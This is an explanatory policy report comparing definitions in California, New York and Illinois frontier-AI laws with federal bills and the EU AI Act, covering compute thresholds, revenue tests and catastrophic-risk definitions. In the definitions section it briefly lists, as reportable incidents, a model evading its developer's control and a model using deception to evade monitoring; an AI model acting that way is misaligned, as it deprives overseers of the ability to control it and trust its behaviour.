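# Should state AI-safety laws use federal or international definitions of catastrophic risk?

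## State frontier-AI laws and what their definitions decide

Frontier-AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose artificial-intelligence models, because these models might contribute to harm on a very large scale. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws, but Congress has not. Each law depends on a few definitions, which set how much computing makes a model "frontier", how big a company must be before the heavier rules apply, how much harm is "catastrophic", and which events a company must report. A state legislature can take these definitions from federal law, if any exists, or from international rules such as the European Union's AI Act, or it can write its own. Legislators, developers and lawyers disagree about which option is best and about the drawbacks of having definitions that differ from place to place.

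The definitions in these laws determine which companies have any duties under them. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 9 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and has never trained a larger one. All three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so the company need not publish a safety plan or report an accident, however strict those requirements are. Another 2 × 10^25 operations would make it subject to all of these requirements. The EU's threshold is 10^25, as the think tank Third Way explains in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, so the same model far exceeds it.

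Defining frontier AI too broadly can subject relatively benign models to needless regulation, a concern raised at the start of the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). A definition that is too narrow can also leave out a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

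States are facing this choice now. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to update the state's definitions of covered models and developers. Michigan and Massachusetts were discussing similar bills in mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

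### The three laws in outline

California was the first state to enact a frontier-AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states.

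New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025 in a rather different form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

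Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Under the act, large developers must begin filing disclosure statements with the state on 1 January 2027, when the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers also take effect. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

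| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
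| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Few companies are large enough for these rules to apply to them in full. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* put the number under California's law at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The other two laws should cover mostly the same companies. A developer within the scope of California's or New York's law "will almost certainly be in scope" in Illinois if it does business there, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier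 AI* (2026).

### Four kinds of definition

Each law defines more than a dozen terms, but its definitions of models, developers, harms and incidents largely determine how it applies.

A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Legislators took the 10^26 threshold from a 2023 federal executive order. It refers to the total number of operations, not the number per second, and Third Way compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

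A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition requires both the level of harm and one of these behaviours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* incorrectly lists the casualty figure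 and the three behaviours as alternatives. On that reading, a model that evaded its developer's control but hurt nobody would count.

Frontier developers must report four types of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model, causing death or injury; and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk.

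These definitions depend on one another. A developer is a frontier developer only if it has a frontier model, so everything that follows depends on the compute threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk affects nearly as much. Two of the four types of incident refer to catastrophic risk, a framework is defined as a set of protocols for managing it, and the ban on misleading statements covers statements about it. If a state raised the casualty figure from 50 to 100 to match an outside rule, its frameworks could cover less and its developers would have less to report, even if the sections on frameworks and reports stayed the same. A legislature that borrows one definition therefore has to check the others too.

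The three states' definitions are currently almost the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) marks the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk as identical, and Illinois copied them. The remaining differences are small. For example, all three laws say that sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, and Illinois also excludes sharing mainly for research.

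### Shared definitions, different duties

Definitions determine which companies a law covers and for what. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

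The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined, because the main civil-penalty clause in all three laws covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is legally required to report a critical safety incident, but that clause does not apply to it if it fails to report.

California's and Illinois's laws share their definitions but impose different duties. A company that counts as a large frontier developer in one state also counts as one in the other, but it has 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and 15 days in California. Illinois will also require a yearly audit, which California does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the shared template "a de facto national compliance standard" but tells developers to plan for each state's own requirements on audits,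 whistleblowers and regulators.

Frameworks can also share duties but differ in scope. CSIS compared nine: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine included the same four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and mitigate them. They differed in which businesses along the supply chain, which models, which risks and how much harm they covered. The EU's regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law, even though the basic tasks it gives developers are similar.

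When companies complain about the cost of a "patchwork" of state laws, that cost may come from deadlines, audits and filing offices, which harmonising definitions would not change. If a state adopted the EU's compute threshold and kept all its present duties, those duties would extend to companies that now have none.

Coverage also depends on provisions outside the definitions. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research. California's law has neither provision. A legislature could therefore copy another's definitions exactly and still regulate a different set of organizations.

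### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute can displace, or "preempt", state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer that Congress meant to, for instance because no one could obey both laws at once.

How much state law survives a federal statute depends on how Congress writes it. The federal minimum wage is a floor. Covered employers must pay at least that rate, and states may require more, as California does. If Congress had barred states from requiring more, the federal rate would be a ceiling on state minimum wages.

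Under a federal floor for AI regulation, a state could match the federal definition or keep a lower compute threshold or casualty figure, and so regulate more companies or more risks. A ceiling would remove that choice, but only within the ceiling's scope, which would also depend on definitions. For example, a federal statute that displaced state rules on "frontier models" might leave state rules on other models in place.

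SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. It also bars cities and counties in California from enforcing rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power. Both legislatures have thus restricted local regulation, much as supporters of a federal ceiling want to restrict state regulation.

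### The outside standards a state could follow

No federal statute yet sets a computing, revenue or harm threshold for catastrophic risk from AI. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared in September. In December, with Democrats due to control both chambers from January, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections. For now, a state that wants to "match federal law" has to choose between a revoked order, a bill and a guess at what Congress will enact.

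The revoked order is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the state laws still use. According to CSIS, a June 2026 order set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

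The bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), and a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The main candidate abroad is the EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a broader category than catastrophic risk. The compute threshold is 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below it case by case, based on their capabilities. The safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice details how developers of these models can comply with the Act.

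The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they now have 20 signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the commitments contain no compute threshold or casualty figure for a legislature to copy. A legislature can still adopt the idea of a published framework, as the three states have in effect done.

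## Compute thresholds in state, federal and European rules

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, when no known model came close to it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The first model to exceed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that the order's thresholds were meant to be temporary, pending consultation.

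The order also contained thresholds that the states did not adopt. One was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Another applied to computing clusters, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives it as 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

California's SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure and also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act with the same compute and cost tests. Both bills had a second tier for cheaper models derived from larger ones. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models costing at least $10 million, and the first RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which learn from another model's outputs, from $5 million. SB 53 dropped the cost test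 and the second tier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's final text did the same.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further test for the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
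| RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Replaced March 2026 |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | 10^26 | None | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | None | Bill in Congress |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10^25; 10^24 for mainly biological data | None | Took effect January 2025 |

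The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold at 10^26. So does the bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. So a state that keeps 10^26 is already using the number most likely to appear in a federal statute.

The Treasury rule prohibits certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 operations to train, and requires investors to notify the department of some others from 10^23. It is meant to keep American money out of foreign military technology, so it is a poor guide to which domestic companies should publish safety plans. But it shows that federal rules do not share a single threshold, and that federal officials have not treated 10^26 as the point where AI becomes dangerous.

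### Which operations count

A compute threshold means little unless the law specifies which computing counts toward it. Developers usually train a model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text and has traditionally used the most computing. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples before using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well.

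The definition in California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, adds together the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording.

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the computing used in pre-training with a simple formula:

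operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

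That is more than three times the EU threshold and just over a third of the American one. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The example model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training alone.

Suppose the developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California and New York. If the law counted only pre-training, the model would stay far below the threshold no matter how much reinforcement learning followed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy gone wrong, because reinforcement learning has become more important since regulators chose that measure. The state laws largely avoid this problem because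 they count reinforcement learning too.

A model's advertised size can also be a misleading guide to its training compute. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, pre-training on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

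Adding the stages together raises the question of whether the laws cover companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The fine-tuned model is over the threshold if the original run counts. The start-up should still not be covered, because California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold when training the model.

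The FRONTIER Act counts the same named stages as the state laws, but its list ends with "other substantial modification" instead of "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, neither of which has to involve training. The difference should rarely matter, since the bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, but a state that copied the phrase would also have to decide whether to copy its odd definition.

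Distillation and synthetic data are harder to account for. The American texts do not specify whether the compute a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one counts towards the smaller model's total. The EU AI Act measures cumulative training compute, which under its recitals includes synthetic data generation. A state that adopted the EU's threshold but kept the American wording on training stages could therefore cover a slightly different set of models than the EU does.

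### The EU threshold as a presumption

In the American laws, the 10^26 threshold determines whether a model is covered. The EU's 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risk despite the compute used to train it.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission may consider when it designates a model below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time or energy of training, results on capability tests, and reach in the European market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users can count as having high reach. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria do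 not identify.

A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations could turn out to be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It would be below every threshold for general-purpose models in the table, but the Commission could still designate it based on its test results. The developer would then have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. California, New York and Illinois would have to amend their definitions before their laws could cover the model.

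California's legislature considered, but dropped, a provision closer to the European arrangement. According to CSIS, an earlier draft of SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would have required a new statute, so the process would have been slower than the EU's but more democratic.

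In the EU, basic duties on technical documentation and copyright begin at about 10^23, as CSIS explains. The 10^25 figure that Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives as the EU threshold for general-purpose models is the higher threshold for systemic risk. Even above 10^23, a model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech would not be general enough to count as general-purpose, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*.

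These features make the EU's threshold hard to adopt by itself. If a state wrote 10^25 into SB 53 and changed nothing else, its rule would be stricter than the EU's for a harmless model just above the threshold, because the developer could not rebut it, and weaker for a dangerous model just below, because no authority could designate it. To match the European definition, the state would need an authority to hear rebuttals and make designations, with staff who can judge a model's capabilities. The Commission has had formal powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

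The European threshold may change. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published work on the compute threshold in October 2025. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a state that had switched to 10^25 to harmonise its rules would match neither the federal nor the European figure.

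### How many models lie above each line

According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Crowell, writing two months later, repeats projections that about 30 models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Epoch AI also published those projections, in May 2025. Its researchers extended past trends in investment, hardware and the number of new models, and expected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Their conservative scenario had about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and their aggressive one had 80 and 528. A count of three is below even the conservative scenario.

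Missing information probably explains much of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that training details for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are no longer public. These details include the number of parameters, the dataset size and the length of training, which outsiders need for the formula above. The charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* show a model only if someone has estimated the relevant quantity, so a very large model with no estimate does not appear.

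In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also reported that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the American threshold. Either the leading companies fell behind that trend or the public record no longer includes their largest runs.

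There is some evidence that companies held back on giant training runs for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how they put a great deal of computing into experiments on training more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. Still, the true number is almost certainly higher than three.

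Estimates for individual models are also uncertain. CSIS places GPT-4.5 above 10^26, but Epoch's detailed list from mid-2025 gives it 6.4 × 10^25 and labels the estimate low-precision. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6, the model is over the threshold. The same list puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but marks the figure as speculative, and in Epoch's main database a speculative figure can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

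That list contains 33 models above 10^25, far more than the roughly eighteen that CSIS reports for a year later. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate. Epoch's researchers included OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, because of their performance and the computing power available to the company. They believed another 22 models were under 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out.

The uncertainty about models also makes it unclear which companies are covered. CSIS concludes that SB 53's heavier duties would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, while Brookings expected them to reach five to eight companies. The Brookings figure is more plausible because the public estimates capture so little. A developer's legal status depends on its actual computing, which it knows, not on Epoch's estimate.

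Regulators cannot easily check the training compute that developers report. When Ansari reviewed EU and US rules in April 2026, neither jurisdiction had established an independent technical way to verify it. Cloud companies' billing records are useful evidence because they show which chips a customer used and for how long. Those records would not cover a developer that trained in its own data centres or split the work among several providers.

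Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a pre-training run, count once. But California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and also for a substantially modified version of an existing one. The number of reports could therefore grow faster than the number of large training runs.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in additional developers. Epoch's list places models from Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, Inflection and Saudi Aramco between the two thresholds, and several of these companies have no listed model above 10^26. Whether they would face a state's heavier duties would then depend on that state's revenue test.

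### Whether compute tracks danger

The best-known objection to these thresholds is in Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous".

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, addressed the objection with much lighter duties rather than a better measure of danger, so a misplaced threshold mattered less. Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed SB 53, calling the threshold "an acceptable starting point" while warning that it might miss some powerful models, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

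A model's training compute gives a regulator some indication of its capability. When Epoch's researchers lack training details for a language model, they estimate its compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute they knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Among models from a similar period, a compute gap that large usually indicates a difference in capability, but a small gap is a much weaker guide.

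The proxy can fail near a threshold. In that check, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU threshold, but its test scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, enough for the EU to presume that a model poses systemic risk. At the high end of compute, reviewers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, though Transformer describes those two as smaller models.

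Specialised biological models are the clearest case for Newsom's point. Epoch's researchers looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. A model that could help design a pathogen might therefore be far below both thresholds. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, but the state laws have no equivalent. A lower threshold would not be enough to include such models, because a foundation model must also be trained on broad data and designed for general output.

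Distillation also weakens the link, since a small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities with a fraction of the original computing. New York's first text addressed distillation by name. CSIS notes that developers might find other ways to make small and powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. The final text covers small models, distilled or not, only if they pass 10^26 themselves.

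Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing power when someone uses it, for example to reason for longer or to try a problem many times. None of the training thresholds counts this computing, including those in the state laws, which count reinforcement learning by adding training stages together. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that training thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but that they cannot govern what happens after training.

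Training also becomes more efficient. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. An ability that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 3 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then build a model as capable as one the states regulate today without having any duties under their laws, although the EU's presumption would still apply.

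Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. If open-weight models need less computing than the closed models did, abilities that first appear above the threshold could appear below it within a year.

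A fixed threshold can also become too broad. If more than 200 models pass 10^26 operations by 2030, many of them will be ordinary by that year's standards. Raising the threshold would exclude them, but it would also exempt new models that are more efficient and more capable than those the law originally covered.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just short of the threshold to avoid regulation, leaving their models more error-prone than necessary. They offer no example of a company doing so. The incentive seems weak where the main consequence of crossing the threshold is a transparency report, and it would be stronger under a law that required costly audits or licences.

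Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom commissioned after the veto, conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. They suggest that it may work best as a simple first filter to identify developers that deserve closer scrutiny. The EU's system roughly follows that pattern. The states apply the filter and then impose duties without further scrutiny, which is easier to defend while those duties are mostly disclosure.

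### Defining the frontier by capability

A legislature could instead define the frontier by what models can do. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

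This kind of relative test would adjust as the technology advanced. It would cover an efficient open-weight model four months behind the leading models, whether its training took 10^26 operations or a tenth of that. Older models would automatically drop out, so the number of covered models would not necessarily grow to hundreds by 2030.

The first difficulty with a threshold based on test results is timing. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its plans and budget before the run begins, but it cannot know the test results until there is a model to test. Bommasani and colleagues observe that this makes some duties hard to impose. A state cannot sensibly require a company to take precautions during training if the company learns only afterwards that the law applied to it.

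If a threshold depends on test results, someone has to choose the tests. Two reasonable sets could rank the same models differently, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to dispute the choice. Compute thresholds at least use operations, which engineers already know how to count. Brundage and colleagues accept that proxies such as compute are easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. These advantages help explain why legislators prefer them.

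A company's status would also depend on its competitors. If a rival released a much better model, a developer could drop out of the frontier group even though its own model was no less dangerous. The number of covered systems would also change if progress in the field sped up or slowed down. A specialised biological model with poor general scores would fall outside this definition, as it does the 10^26 threshold, unless the law added separate tests for particular dangers.

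Self-assessment is a problem under either approach. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether they were covered, and very few reported anything. A capability test would leave companies more room for such judgements than a count of operations would. A state would probably need independent evaluators, or an agency able to overrule the developer.

The Trump administration's 2026 order on voluntary access to frontier models contains no compute threshold. Crowell reports that it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered. This arrangement can respond quickly to a new capability, but it gives state legislatures no federal threshold to copy.

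## Revenue and spending thresholds for developers

If a law had only a compute threshold, a start-up with one frontier model would have the same duties as the largest technology company. California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They therefore added the $500 million revenue test, which New York and Illinois copied, and applied the heavier duties only to developers above it.

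### What revenue measures

The $500 million test is meant to identify companies that can afford to comply. It does not measure how dangerous their models are. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition focused on "well-resourced" developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a September hearing, also says the stricter duties apply to "better-resourced" companies.

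The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. The committee lists the increase to $500 million among several amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Other amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final threshold probably reflects that bargaining more than any calculation of what a company can afford.

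Gross revenue is a rough guide to a developer's resources. It includes sales of products unrelated to AI and doesn't reflect losses or money from investors. Under a revenue test, a start-up that has raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing counts as small, while a company with $600 million in sales and a $1 billion loss counts as large.

The revenue test is at least easy to apply. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine their status before training begins, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. A company can usually work out last year's revenue early in the new year, well before it finishes its next model. Outsiders can check a listed company's accounts, but many start-ups are private and do not publish theirs.

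Using the previous year's revenue also delays the laws' effect on fast-growing companies. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not count as a large developer in any of the three states until 1 January 2028. Before then, it could release several frontier models without publishing a framework.

### Tests based on computing costs

The $100 million test in New York's first RAISE Act measured computing costs instead of revenue. The State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, an early version of the bill, placed the pre-release duties for a model on its "large developer".

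A Michigan bill, HB 4668, defines a large developer by computing costs alone. The developer must have built a foundation model using at least $5 million of computing, valued at market prices, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). It must also have spent more than $100 million on computing in total over the past 12 months, according to BillTrack50's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act*. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025).

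A simple calculation shows how these dollar figures relate to the compute thresholds. Suppose that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. The cost of 10^26 operations is then

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) × $2 ≈ $139 million.

At that price, almost any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also cost more than $100 million, so a cost test at that level would exclude hardly any developers. Michigan's $5 million threshold would cover about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could therefore count as large under Michigan's definition without ever having trained a frontier model, if it spent enough on smaller ones.

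A fixed cost threshold excludes more developers as computing gets cheaper, even if their models are just as capable. If the price per operation halved, 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, and a developer could train a frontier model without reaching a $100 million threshold.

### The two federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its definition of a large frontier developer largely matches the states', according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But under the draft, a company must also have more than $50 million in gross revenue to be any kind of frontier developer. A company with $45 million in revenue would have none of the draft's duties for frontier developers, however large its model.

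The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, creates two size categories instead of setting such a minimum. To fall into either category, a developer must meet both its revenue condition and its spending condition.

| Rule | Size test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| RAISE Act, first version | Compute costs over $100 million | Not annual |
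| Michigan HB 4668 | One model with at least $5 million of computing, and over $100 million of computing in total | Total covers the past 12 months |
| June 2026 federal draft | Largely the states' test for "large"; over $50 million in revenue to be covered at all | Largely as in the states for "large" |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months |
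| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | None | None |

Spread evenly over three years, the bill's lower revenue condition is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure. The higher one is about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times that figure. A state that wanted to match the bill would have to choose between them. The lower category seems the closer match, because the bill would require large developers to publish a framework, hire an auditor each year and register with the government, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously and report at least every six months.

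The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines AI spending as amounts attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence. This includes spending on AI other than frontier models, such as a carmaker's self-driving software. Spending counts whether the company's accounts treat it as an expense or an investment, so a developer that pays $900 million for training hardware would count it all at once instead of spreading the cost over the hardware's life.

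The list of costs that count does not include running a finished model for customers. If a company uses the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, it has to decide how much of the chips' cost to include. Two companies with identical data centres could reach different totals, and outsiders would struggle to check either, whereas revenue is easier to verify.

Developers would have to apply the federal test on the first day of every month, not once a year. A rapidly growing developer would therefore count as a large developer sooner than under the state laws. A company that spent heavily and then stopped could still count as one until that spending was more than 36 months old.

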